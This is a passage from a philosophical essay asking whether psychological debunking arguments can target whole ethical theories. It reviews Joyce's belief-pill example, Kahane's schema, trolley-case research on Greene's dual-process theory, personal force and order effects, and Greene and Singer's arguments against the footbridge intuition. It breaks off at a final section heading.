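# Can psychological debunking arguments target ethical theories as well as particular moral judgments?

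## What is a debunking argument, and what can it be aimed at?

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because of how it came about. Moral philosophers who use such arguments take their causal explanations from psychology, neuroscience, history and evolutionary biology. Some try to cast doubt on a single reaction to an imagined case, while others try to discredit a whole ethical theory, meaning a systematic account of what makes acts right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether the same kind of argument can work against both.

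The usual illustration, with which Königs (2022) opens *Problems for Moral Debunkers*, comes from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, a pill makes anyone who swallows it believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. You have always believed that he lost, but then you learn for certain that someone once slipped you the pill and that your belief comes from it. Joyce thinks this should shake your confidence, and he is surely right. It should do so even though the belief is true, because the pill would have had the same effect if Napoleon had won. Your confidence is therefore not evidence of what happened in the battle, and you have no good reason to be sure until you check a history book.

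Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general schema. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. X explains why S believes that p (the causal premise).
2. X does not track the truth (the epistemic premise).
3. So S's belief that p is unjustified.

Both premises are more demanding than they look. Every belief has a causal history full of accidents. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't count against his belief in relativity. For the causal premise to hold, the bad influence must exclude any process that tracks the truth.

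A process tracks the truth when its outputs reliably indicate what is true. Tossing a coin to decide what to believe fails this test, and so does the love of a mother who admires whatever her son does and would admire the opposite just as much. Writers on evolution and ethics often use a less demanding standard. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, finds that they largely agree that a belief is off track if we can explain why people hold it without assuming that it is true. He thinks this test is too weak. Tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in explaining why anyone expects it today, yet the expectation is justified. In his moral example, a man called Jones tortures someone, and an onlooker judges the act wrong, partly because it causes unwanted agony. That explanation doesn't mention wrongness. But if the agony is what makes the act wrong, the judgment tracks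 the moral facts, because without the agony the act would not be wrong and the onlooker would not judge it wrong. A debunker therefore has to show that the cause of a judgment could produce it even if it were false. In ethics this is hard to show without some prior view about which features of an act matter. This dependence leads to the regress challenge, the charge that a debunker always relies on further moral judgments that need checking.

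People argued this way long before anyone appealed to evolution. Nietzsche traced Christian morality to the resentment of the weak, Marx traced a society's dominant moral and religious views to the interests of its ruling class, and Freud traced belief in God to an unconscious wish for a strong father.

### Why this need not be a genetic fallacy

Many analytic philosophers distrust debunking arguments altogether. Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery", which is how someone came upon an idea, from the "context of justification", which is what supports it, and held that epistemology deals only with justification. John Searle, whom Königs quotes, calls it the genetic fallacy to think that a disreputable origin discredits a claim. Kahane illustrates the worry with the suggestion that Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if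 they did, it would be absurd to count the disease against the views. To reject them, we would have to find something wrong with the reasons Marx gave.

The schema escapes this charge partly because its conclusion concerns only whether a person is justified in believing p, and leaves open whether p is true. It also applies only where the bad cause sustains the belief. If the skin disease merely turned Marx's attention to alienation, and he then found good reasons that sustained his belief, the causal premise is false and the debunking argument fails. But if the disease also made bad reasons look convincing to him, his arguments were rationalizations (reasons found afterwards for a judgment that other causes had produced), and the causal premise may be true. Some of those arguments might still be good. Kahane replies that this would show only that the belief could be justified, not that Marx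 was justified in holding it.

It is usually best to examine the reasons for a belief and ignore how people came to hold it, but in ethics people often run out of reasons early. Someone who asks why pain is bad in itself will not get much of an answer beyond an invitation to think about pain. At that point people rely on an intuition, an immediate judgment that they do not infer from anything else. If the cause of the intuition has nothing to do with its truth, they have no further argument to fall back on. And as Kahane points out, someone who has just lost their only ground for a belief has little motive to look for another.

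Epistemologists would call the discovery of the pill an undercutting defeater. It removes the support that a piece of evidence seemed to give a conclusion, without showing that the conclusion is false. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the conclusion is false, such as reliable dispatches reporting a French victory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* compares unreliable moral judgments to faulty scientific instruments, and the comparison fits undercutting well. If we learn that a thermometer is stuck at twenty degrees, we stop consulting it, but we do not conclude that the room is at some other temperature, because the room may happen to be at twenty degrees.

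It follows that debunking one side of a moral dispute does not establish the other. Showing that nobody is justified in believing an act wrong does not justify anyone in believing it permissible. Kahane allows at most that the rival belief becomes more credible relative to the debunked one, and the rival may have a dubious origin too.

### Debunking some moral beliefs, or all of them

Selective debunking tries to discredit some moral beliefs while relying on others. Its best-known practitioners are Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, and the philosopher Peter Singer. Global debunking targets all moral beliefs. Sharon Street argues that natural selection has shaped our values so thoroughly that, if evaluative truths existed independently of our attitudes, we would have little reason to think our beliefs were anywhere near them. She concludes that we should give up the idea of such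 independent truths. Joyce argues that we do not need to assume moral judgments are true to explain, through evolution, why humans make them. He concludes that we have no grounds for holding them.

Kahane observes that selective debunkers who rely on evolution share the global argument's epistemic premise, that natural selection does not track evaluative truth. They therefore need to explain why this premise would undermine only the beliefs they target and not all evaluative beliefs.

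He also thinks that both kinds of argument presuppose objectivism, the view that evaluative truths do not depend on our attitudes, because if our deepest concerns are the source of value, there is no independent truth that evolution could have led us to miss. A critic of utilitarianism who rejected objectivism, as Bernard Williams did, could then dismiss the arguments of Greene and Singer altogether. Sinclair thinks a debunker need only assume that moral judgments can be justified at all, which many opponents of objectivism accept. Sinclair's view seems better for arguments that draw on psychology, because even someone who thinks that morality comes from our considered attitudes can worry that a judgment made in a passing rage misrepresents those attitudes.

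### Two theories and three trolley cases

These disputes most often involve utilitarianism and deontology. According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, with each person's well-being counting equally. It is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of views on which only outcomes make acts right or wrong. According to deontology, some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome, because they break a duty, violate a right or treat a person merely as a means. Kant's Categorical Imperative, which in one version forbids treating anyone merely as a means, is the classic deontological principle.

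A few imaginary accidents have become the standard place to set the two against each other:

- *Standard.* A runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track. A bystander can throw a switch and send it down a side track, where it will kill one person.
- *Push.* The trolley is again heading for five people. The bystander is on a footbridge over the track, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy person off the bridge into its path, which will kill that person.
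- *Loop.* The bystander can throw a switch, as in Standard, but the side track curves back and rejoins the main one, so that the trolley would come round and hit the five anyway. It will not reach them only because a heavy person is on the side track, whose body will stop it.

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, credit the first trolley case to Philippa Foot in 1967 and the pushing version to Judith Jarvis Thomson in 1976. Loop appears in Thomson (1985), *The Trolley Problem*. In all three cases one person dies if the bystander acts and five die otherwise, so a utilitarian who counts only deaths will recommend acting every time. Yet many people feel that the bystander may throw the switch in Standard but must not push in Push. Deontologists welcome these reactions, which remain a problem for utilitarians.

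Reactions like these are case intuitions, immediate judgments about a particular act or situation, and moral philosophers use them much as scientists use observations. Foot asked why a trolley driver may steer into one person to spare five, when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to provide organs for five dying ones. She answered that killing one is worse than letting five die. A surgeon who does nothing only lets five people die, but a driver who does nothing kills five. Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who kills nobody by doing nothing. If Foot's principle were true, the bystander would have to leave the switch alone. Thomson thinks he may throw it, so she rejects the principle.

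Thomson uses Loop in the same way against another principle, the proposal that the surgeon acts wrongly because he uses his patient. On her rough test, an agent uses the one to save the five only if the agent could not have saved them had the one vanished beforehand. By that test, the surgeon uses his patient, while the bystander in Standard uses nobody. In Loop, the bystander does need the person on the side track, but Thomson still thinks he may turn the trolley, since a bit of extra track can hardly make a major moral difference. Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011), in *Putting the Trolley in Order*, describe her as using the case to question the Doctrine of Double Effect, on which it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Her argument relies on the intuition about Loop as a premise, and it would lose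 that premise if the intuition came from a source that had nothing to do with right and wrong.

### The possible targets

How philosophers build their theories suggests what a debunker might target besides case intuitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, most use the method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. They adjust principles and judgments to one another, in light of relevant arguments and background theories, until they all agree. Everything is open to revision, so someone may reject a principle because of a striking case, or give up a reaction to a case because of an attractive principle. Rawls admitted only considered judgments, which exclude those people make when they are frightened or upset, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The method therefore already screens judgments by their causes, and a psychological debunker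 can claim to be extending that screening.

The smallest target is an intuition about a single case. Greene and Singer attack the feeling that it is wrong to push in Push. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, disputes the claim that brain research discredits deontological intuitions about cases while sparing consequentialist ones. A debunker can also target the agreement about an intuition. Most philosophers think that Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give its user a lifetime of pleasant illusions, refutes the view that only pleasure is good. Kahane reports Tim Mulgan's comment that many undergraduates are unmoved by the example and that few of those go on to become philosophers. The consensus may therefore owe a good deal to which students become philosophers.

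A debunking argument can also target a general intuition, an immediate judgment that an abstract principle is true. Rawls counted considered judgments "at all levels of generality", so a principle can have some credibility of its own before anyone tests it on cases. Roger Crisp is very confident in the principle that it is rational to care about one's own good. Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter reply that evolution favors animals that look after themselves, and that this is enough to explain why the principle seems so obvious. The argument has the same form as one against an intuition about a case, but the evidence may be harder to get, since an experimenter can vary the details of a trolley story more easily than the details of a principle.

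An independent argument for a theory is a different sort of target. Some Kantians hold that the Categorical Imperative follows from pure reason, without relying on intuitions about cases like the footbridge dilemma. Rawls argued for his principles of justice by asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Norman Daniels, who did much to develop reflective equilibrium, insisted that such background arguments must not rely on the same judgments that already support the principles, or they would add no support. If an argument meets that condition, debunking the case intuitions leaves it untouched, though a critic can still look for a false premise or a bad inference. A debunker would instead have to make a claim about what causes a particular person to accept it. Kahane thinks this can succeed because, if debunked intuitions really drive someone's belief in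 the Categorical Imperative, claiming to have derived it from pure reason does not help.

The last possible target is a whole theory. "Debunking" is ambiguous here, because a theory can rest on all of the supports just described. Suppose a deontologist is sure that it is wrong to push in Push, finds it obvious that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, and accepts a Kantian derivation of that principle. One way to debunk her theory is to take away her evidence for it. The debunker would have to undercut both intuitions and deal with the derivation, because if any of the three survived, she would still have some reason to be a deontologist.

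A debunking argument can also discredit her reasoning without challenging her evidence. Greene does this when he calls deontology "a kind of moral confabulation", which means rationalization with made-up reasons that the person sincerely believes. The claim is that she would have found some argument for what she already felt. This is higher-order evidence, or evidence about how well she has assessed her evidence. Experiments on trolley cases may reveal what sways people's intuitions, but finding out whether Kantians came to their arguments by rationalizing requires studying Kantians.

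## What evidence is there that some moral intuitions are unreliable?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which ordinary people judge trolley cases and similar dilemmas. Some psychologists have tried to find out what goes on in people's minds while they judge. Others have changed a detail that seems morally irrelevant, such as the order of the cases, and checked whether the answers changed.

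Philosophers have paid most attention to Greene's dual-process theory. According to Greene, automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgments, such as disapproving of killing one person to save several, while controlled cognitive processes drive characteristically utilitarian ones, such as approving of it. He classifies judgments by the theory that would most naturally justify them, so someone who thinks it wrong to push in Push makes a characteristically deontological judgment even if she has never heard of deontology.

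### Brain scans and brain damage

Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, wanted to explain why most people judge Standard and Push differently. They proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes more emotion than the thought of throwing a switch. To test this, they used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow as a sign of neural activity. They ran the experiment twice, each time with nine undergraduates, who read 60 dilemmas in the scanner and pressed a button to call each proposed act "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

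Some of the dilemmas, such as whether to take a bus or a train, had nothing to do with morality. The researchers divided the moral ones into "personal" and "impersonal". A dilemma was personal if the act was likely to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat. Push was personal, and so was throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. Standard was impersonal because the bystander only redirects a trolley that was already a threat. Keeping the money from a lost wallet was also impersonal.

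During the personal dilemmas, the students showed more activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion. They showed less in areas linked to working memory, which people use to hold information in mind while they reason. The second experiment reproduced most of this pattern.

In the second experiment the researchers also timed the answers. If people have an immediate emotional objection to pushing, anyone who approves has to overcome it and should take longer to answer, much as people hesitate when they see the word "red" printed in green ink and have to say "green". The students were slower to answer "appropriate" than "inappropriate" in personal dilemmas, and there was no such difference in the other dilemmas.

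The timing result has not held up. McGuire and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed the data and found that the difference disappeared without a handful of dilemmas. These described acts that almost everyone quickly rejected, which lowered the average time for "inappropriate" answers. Greene replied that McGuire and colleagues had conflated the dual-process theory with the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas, and that the two are independent. That seems fair, but it means the dual-process theory needs other support.

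The brain scans give less support than they first seemed to. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that the 2001 study compared kinds of dilemma, not kinds of answer, so it gave no evidence that people who approve of pushing use different parts of the brain from people who disapprove. Greene's team made that comparison in 2004. When people approved of a personal harm for the greater good, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which the team associated with abstract reasoning and self-control, was more active. But activity in an area linked to emotion also predicted approval, and the team conceded that it was too simple to associate utilitarian judgments wholly with cognition and other judgments wholly with emotion.

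Quinlan and Cohen also object that most of these brain areas have several functions. The supposedly emotional ones belong largely to the default mode network, which is active when people's minds wander and, according to more recent evidence, when they hold detailed information in memory. Activity there is therefore weak evidence of an emotional reaction.

Patients with brain damage provide better evidence, and Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, think much of the strongest support for the theory now comes from them. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, can reason well in general but cannot use emotional responses when making decisions. If the theory is right, they should be unusually willing to push, and several studies have found that they are. In one of these, which Quinlan and Cohen discuss, six such patients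 endorsed more utilitarian acts in difficult personal dilemmas than healthy people did. Caviola and Greene add that some patients with damage to the hippocampus, who have trouble working out an action's consequences, give fewer utilitarian answers than usual, although one study conflicts with this finding.

Quinlan and Cohen are not persuaded, because the six patients' damage included a region that Greene's team had said plays a role in utilitarian judgment, so the patients should have become less utilitarian. Greene answered that they had lost the emotional response that reasoning normally has to override. That is plausible, though he adjusted the theory only after seeing the result. Even so, the patients make it hard to deny that emotion contributes to people's ordinary reluctance to push. The evidence has been much less favorable to the theory's separate claim that approving of pushing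 takes deliberation.

### Distraction, time pressure and fast utilitarian answers

If controlled reasoning produces utilitarian judgments, interfering with reasoning should make those judgments slower and less common. Greene and four colleagues tested this prediction in 2008 with 82 students. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* describes one of their dilemmas, in which enemy soldiers will find a group of people in hiding unless a parent smothers a crying baby. The baby will die anyway if the soldiers find them. While judging such dilemmas, some participants had to watch a stream of numerals and respond whenever a 5 appeared.

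The extra task slowed utilitarian judgments and left the speed of deontological ones unchanged, as the theory predicts. But it did not make utilitarian judgments rarer. Greene's team suggested that participants were determined to overcome the distraction. Scientific American objects that this makes sense only if participants knew in advance that they wanted to reach a utilitarian answer. The task also had participants watch for numerals, which may itself explain the slowdown. Utilitarian answers often depend on counting lives, so participants may have slowed down to recheck the numbers. Watching for letters or colors might not have had the same effect.

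Larger experiments have mostly found no significant effect. Tinghög and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, made 543 people answer under time pressure and 559 others wait before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6 percent of the time and the delayed group 45.3 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. In a separate experiment, they compared 143 people who had a distracting task with 168 who did not, and again found no significant difference.

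Across 68 studies of this kind, with 14,003 participants, encouraging deliberation or removing an obstacle to it raised utilitarian judgment by an average of 0.06 standard deviations. Even 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.12, so the true average may well be zero. For studies that used only personal dilemmas, where the theory should do best, the estimate is 0.03. Small studies also seem to have been more likely to be published if their results supported the theory, and one standard correction for this brings the overall estimate to slightly below zero. Defenders of the theory can reply that many of the distractions and time limits may not have worked. In studies where a check confirmed that they did work, the average is 0.11, which is still very small for a theory in which deliberation is so important.

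Other experiments suggest that people can take account of the greater good without deliberating. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, gave people a demanding memory task while they considered two versions of each dilemma. In one version, sacrificing a few people would save many. In the other, it would save fewer than it killed, so both a utilitarian and a deontologist would reject it. People who rejected the sacrifice were less confident when it would have saved many, and the memory task did not remove this difference. They had apparently noticed the reason for the sacrifice even with little capacity left for reasoning.

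To study people's first reactions to moral dilemmas, Bago and De Neys (2019) asked participants to answer each dilemma twice, first immediately, under time pressure and while doing a memory task, and then with as much time as they liked. Most of those who gave a utilitarian answer the second time had already given it the first time. If Greene's theory were right, we would expect many of them to start with a deontological reaction and then reason their way out of it.

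Reflection may even strengthen attention to moral rules. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports three experiments by Nyx Ng and colleagues, who used 48 dilemmas to measure separately how much people respond to consequences, how much they respond to moral norms, and how much they prefer doing nothing. An ordinary trolley experiment can't separate these influences, because someone may answer "don't push" out of respect for the victim, indifference to the five, or reluctance to get involved. Participants who thought about the reasons for their judgments became more sensitive to norms.

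Quinlan and Cohen's general complaint about the field centers on this mixing. A researcher who infers a person's type of reasoning from a single answer has to assume that everyone reasons in one of only two ways, that each way always leads to one particular answer, and that nobody makes mistakes. If half of the participants choose to act, half may be utilitarians, or all may be guessing. But I would not count this only against Greene.

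If people's answers are such a poor guide to their reasoning, then the fact that distraction didn't change those answers is also weaker evidence against his theory.

### Personal force

Experimenters have had more success identifying what people find objectionable about pushing someone than determining what role deliberation plays. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) proposed that it is "personal force". An agent uses personal force when their own muscles generate the force that directly strikes the victim, as in pushing someone with the hands or with a pole. Shooting someone does not count, because an explosion drives the bullet, and neither does dropping someone through a trapdoor, because gravity pulls them down.

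Pushing someone off a footbridge also involves touching him and standing close to him. To separate these factors, the researchers approached people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each person one of four versions of Push. In one version the agent, Joe, pushes the victim with his hands. In another he uses a pole, which removes the touching but keeps the personal force. In the other two he opens a trapdoor with a switch, standing either next to the victim or far away. The paper reports 620 participants in total, though the four groups it lists add up to 468.

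Participants rated the act on a nine-point scale of moral acceptability. It made no significant difference whether Joe operated the trapdoor from nearby or far away, or whether he pushed with his hands or the pole. But they rated pushing with the pole 0.40 standard deviations less acceptable than using the switch from the same spot. Caviola and Greene report a similar contrast: 59 percent approved of using a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor, while only 31 percent approved of pushing him by hand.

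The researchers asked participants how they thought Joe's plan would turn out in real life, since people might object to pushing only because they doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley. Those who expected the plan to go worse than the story said rated the act as less acceptable, but the effect of personal force remained after the researchers allowed for these expectations. The effect also appeared when they gave 91 people online a different story, in which a speedboat can reach five drowning people in time only if it sheds a passenger who cannot swim. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), the average rating was 2.28 for pushing him out by hand, 2.33 for pushing him out with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that he tumbled off the back.

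Personal force seems to matter mainly when the agent harms someone on purpose. In a further experiment with 366 people, Greene and colleagues compared Loop, in which the bystander needs the body of the person on the side track to stop the trolley, with a version in which a heavy weight behind the person stops it, so that his death is only a side effect. People did not judge Loop any more harshly than the version with the weight. In two other stories, Joe has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and a man is in his way. In one, Joe runs and knocks the man off by colliding with him. In the other, he pushes the man off to clear the way. Of the four stories, only the deliberate push received significantly lower ratings than the rest.

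The researchers then reanalyzed ratings of 19 other dilemmas from an earlier study, in which higher numbers again meant greater permissibility:

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |

People distinguish much more sharply between harming someone as a means and harming someone as a side effect when the agent uses personal force. Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, accepts that the distinction still has a relatively weak effect without personal force. He also lists results that personal force cannot explain. For example, people recoil from firing a fake gun at someone, even though firing a gun is more like throwing a switch than like pushing.

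*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) reports a repeat of the 2009 experiments in 45 countries. Personal force lowered people's ratings in Eastern, Southern and Western countries, so the basic finding is not peculiar to passers-by in New York and Boston. The study also confirmed in Western countries that the effect depends on whether the agent intends the harm, but the evidence for this elsewhere was inconclusive.

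### Order effects and framing

Whether personal force makes an act worse is a disputed moral question. But hardly anyone thinks the order in which someone reads the stories makes an act worse, so a judgment that changes with that order looks like a clearer case of error.

In *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, Yeo describes an experiment in which Liao and colleagues had some people read Loop first, others read it after Standard, and others after Push. People approved more of turning the trolley in Loop after reading Standard than after reading Push. Thomson's argument against the Doctrine of Double Effect depends on the intuition about Loop.

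Push itself behaves differently. Wiegmann and colleagues found that people were less willing to approve of the switch in Standard if they had already read about pushing, but that they disapproved of pushing to about the same degree wherever it came in the series. They concluded that order affects judgments about acts that people normally accept and spares judgments about acts that people normally reject. Anyone who wants to discredit the intuition about Push therefore gets little help from order effects. (Professional philosophers also show order effects, which bear on whether expertise protects theorists.)

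Horne and Livengood (2017) raise a different doubt about these experiments, that people may judge a case differently because they learned something from the case before it. Someone who reads Push may notice for the first time that saving more lives does not always justify killing, or that there is something wrong with using a person's body to stop a trolley. If she then judges Loop more strictly, she may be applying what she learned. That need not make her judgment unreliable, just as a juror is not unreliable for changing her view of a defendant as witnesses testify.

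Learning is a serious alternative explanation for Loop, which has a switch, like Standard, and requires someone's body, like Push. People who read Loop after Standard had considered a different case beforehand from people who read it after Push. A better test would have everyone read the same cases in different orders, then give a final verdict on all of them. If the groups still disagreed, they would have drawn different conclusions from the same material, and learning alone would be a much less plausible explanation. Yeo notes that nobody has conclusively ruled out learning in Loop, but assumes for the sake of discussion that it plays no part.

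The number of people who change their minds also matters. An effect can be statistically significant even when most judgments stay the same. Suppose that 60 percent of people approve of an act when cases are presented in one order and 45 percent approve when they are presented in another. The order may have changed the judgments of only 15 people in every hundred. Demaree-Cotton (2016) applied this kind of reasoning to published studies of framing effects, which are changes in judgment caused by how a case is worded or when it is presented, while its facts stay the same. She estimated that about 80 percent of the judgments would have been the same under either framing.

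Her estimate rules out the most alarming reading of these experiments, that moral intuitions are little better than chance. But if order pushes some people toward approval and others away from it, the changes partly cancel, and a comparison of group averages will understate how many people were affected. Even judgments that don't change with order can be wrong.

### Physical distance

Many people feel a stronger duty to rescue a child drowning in front of them than to save a child in a poor country far away. Caviola and Greene list this among the ways ordinary morality departs from utilitarian impartiality. If distance alone produced the difference, the intuition would be a good target for a debunking argument, since it is hard to see why distance should matter in itself.

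But distance usually comes with other differences. We see a nearby child's plight for ourselves instead of hearing about it, the child is more likely to belong to our own community, and we can usually be surer that our help will work. Nagel and Waldmann (2013) ran five experiments to separate distance from these differences, and found that distance alone did not affect how strongly people felt obliged to help. The comparison between the near and far versions of the trapdoor case in the 2009 study supports the same conclusion, although it concerns harming people, not helping them.

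The feeling that we owe more to the nearby child may still be mistaken. But a debunker cannot explain it as a response to distance alone, and the factors that seem to produce it are less obviously irrelevant. I surely have good reason to send help where it is likely to work, and moral philosophers dispute whether I owe more to members of my own community.

### Which findings could serve as premises?

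The safest finding for a debunker to rely on is that personal force influences judgments of Push, as long as the argument does not require it to be the only influence. Researchers have found this effect with different stories and rating scales and in dozens of countries, and the main experiments separated it from the effects of touching and closeness. There is also reasonable evidence, mostly from patients with brain damage, that emotion contributes to these judgments.

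The evidence is much weaker for the other half of the dual-process theory, which says that utilitarian judgments come from slow, careful reasoning. Distraction and haste barely reduce these judgments, and many people reach them immediately, so any argument that relies on this half of the theory has to explain those findings. The order effect in Loop can support only the conditional premise that the intuition is suspect if learning does not account for the change, and the effect does not extend to Push. The claim that distance by itself weakens the sense of duty to help is not a reliable basis for an argument.

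## How do such findings become an argument against an intuition?

An experiment can show what moves people to judge that it is wrong to push in Push, but it cannot show by itself that they are mistaken, or even that they should be less sure. A debunker also needs a premise about what matters morally or about what makes a judgment trustworthy. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) recalls Darwin's amusement at a newspaper squib that credited him with proving that "might is right". Singer agrees that evolution does not prove this. He thinks that Greene's data, too, can count against an intuition only with the help of normative argument, meaning argument about what people ought to do. He and Greene have tried to supply the missing premise in three ways.

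### The argument from evolutionary history

For most of our evolutionary past, Singer observes, people lived in small groups and could hurt one another only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing, strangling or using a stick or stone. He thinks we have inherited an immediate emotional response to that sort of violence. Switches that divert trolleys arrived far too late to affect what we inherited, so the thought of throwing one disturbs us less. Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant’s Soul* (2008), gives much the same explanation. Applied to Push, the argument runs:

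1. People feel that it is wrong to push because natural selection gave their ancestors an aversion to close-up violence.
2. The aversion spread because it helped those ancestors survive and reproduce, and it would have spread whether or not such violence was wrong.
3. So the feeling is not a good reason to believe that it is wrong to push.

Premise 1 is empirical and rather speculative. Personal force affects people's judgments in many countries, as we would expect if the aversion were innate, but parents in all those countries presumably also teach their children not to shove people. In *On the normative insignificance of neuroscience and dual-process theory*, Königs (2018) notes that Greene has since expressed doubts about the evolutionary hypothesis.

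Sinclair's point about the torturer applies to premise 2, even though that premise looks free of moral claims. If shoving people is wrong because it tends to hurt or kill them, then an aversion to shoving was a fairly good guide to wrongness, whatever the reason it spread. A debunker therefore has to explain why the aversion should be a bad guide in the footbridge case.

Greene (2010) gives a possible example of such an explanation in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*. He describes a half-brother and half-sister who met as adults and fell in love, and supposes that both have been sterilized. If people feel revulsion at incest because inbreeding caused genetic disease among our ancestors, and this couple cannot have children, why give the revulsion any weight? Greene adds a moral premise, that the harm an act tended to do in ancestral conditions is irrelevant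 if the act no longer does similar harm. He cautiously concludes that unless someone can justify the condemnation without relying on intuition, we have no reason to think the couple are doing wrong.

This reasoning is persuasive about the couple, but it does not apply to Push. Sterilization removes the harm that the revulsion evolved to prevent, whereas a push from the footbridge still kills a man. If the evolved aversion misleads us there, it must be because it leads us to give too little weight to the five people on the track. The evolutionary explanation does not establish how much weight we should give them.

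The argument may also discredit too much. Berker points out that our capacities for mathematics and science presumably have an evolutionary basis too, so an evolutionary origin cannot be enough to make a belief unjustified. (Whether utilitarian judgments can escape the argument is a separate dispute.) He also rejects two quick arguments that readers might draw from Greene's experiments. One is to distrust the intuition just because it is emotional, which ignores a long tradition of treating emotions as a way of noticing what matters. The other is to distrust it because emotional processes use heuristics, quick rules of thumb that often go wrong. Psychologists can call a rule of thumb about probability unreliable because they know the right answers, but the right answer about Push is what is in dispute.

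Greene concedes that none of these inferences works as a deduction. He claims only that whether a response is emotional, heuristic or an evolutionary by-product can affect how likely it is to be sensitive to the wrong things. This is a sensible retreat, after which the evolutionary story is a reason to examine the intuition about Push more closely, but not a reason to give it up.

Singer has another argument, which is easy to confuse with this one. He argues that it makes no moral difference whether someone was killed in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible only two hundred years ago. He is right, but people who recoil from pushing are not reacting to how long humans have been able to push one another. Königs makes the parallel point about incest. People are probably revolted just because the lovers are siblings, and the harm inbreeding did in the ancient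 past explains why humans have such a response at all. To find out whether an intuition responds to something irrelevant, we need to know which features of the case provoke it.

### The argument from morally irrelevant factors

Experiments on personal force provide this information. Greene's version of the argument, narrowed to Push, is:

1. Whether people judge that it is wrong to kill the man on the footbridge depends partly on whether the agent uses personal force.
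2. Whether the agent uses personal force is irrelevant to whether it is wrong to kill him.
3. So the judgment that it is wrong to push depends partly on something morally irrelevant.
4. So the judgment is at least somewhat unreliable.

Premise 1 is empirical, and premise 2 is moral. The step from 3 to 4 assumes that a judgment is less trustworthy to the extent that irrelevant things influence it, which few people would dispute.

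Premise 2 is attractive. Greene imagines a friend phoning from the trolley tracks for moral advice, and says you would hardly tell him that it depends on whether he has to push the man or can use a switch. Even Berker says that no reasonable philosopher would think it matters morally whether someone does harm with bare hands or from a distance. Königs, following Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, considers this the argument's great strength. Deontologists already agree that personal force does not matter, so Greene is not asking them to accept a utilitarian premise.

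Berker doubts that people's intuitions about trolley cases respond to whether the harm is "personal". In a case he takes from Frances Kamm, a trolley is heading toward five people sitting on a giant revolving tray. Pushing the tray would swing them out of the way, but the tray would then ram a bystander and kill him. Kamm thinks you may push it, even though doing so counts as "personal" under the criteria of the 2001 study. Berker concludes that nobody has yet identified what separates the cases people object to from the ones they don't, and he suspects that the difference, once found, may turn out to matter morally.

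The tray is a good counterexample to the old criteria, but it fits the later results. The bystander's death is a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if he were not there, and personal force has the most effect on judgments when the agent harms someone as a means. This does not fully answer Berker's suspicion, because people may be objecting to a deliberate attack on a person, with personal force only a typical sign of one. But Joe's plan is the same whether he uses the pole or stands beside the man and opens the trapdoor with a switch. In both versions he deliberately sends the man onto the track so that his body will stop the trolley. Greene therefore replies that if personal force makes a difference between these two versions, something irrelevant is affecting people's judgments, whatever else affects them too.

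That reply succeeds, but its conclusion is limited. By Greene's figures, 67 percent of people objected to pushing the man with the pole, and 41 percent of a similar group objected to the trapdoor, which involves no personal force. If we assume that everyone who rejects the trapdoor would also reject the pole, about three in five of those who objected to the pole would have objected even without personal force, and that irrelevant factor made the difference for the other two in five.

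A person who thinks it wrong to push can therefore ask herself whether she would still object if Joe used the trapdoor. If she would, the argument gives her little reason to change her mind, because her objection doesn't depend on personal force. If she wouldn't, she holds two verdicts that are incompatible under premise 2, and she must give one up. The argument doesn't settle which, so she could decide that Joe may push the man after all, or that he may not use the trapdoor either. As Königs describes Greene's idea, if we may sacrifice one person for five without personal force, we may also do it with personal force. This inference is fine, but it starts from a further moral judgment, that Joe may use the trapdoor, which 41 percent of Greene's participants rejected. Starting from Standard, where most people approve, would not help, because Standard also differs from Push in another way,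 which is that the bystander doesn't need anyone's body to stop the trolley.

### Does the science do any work?

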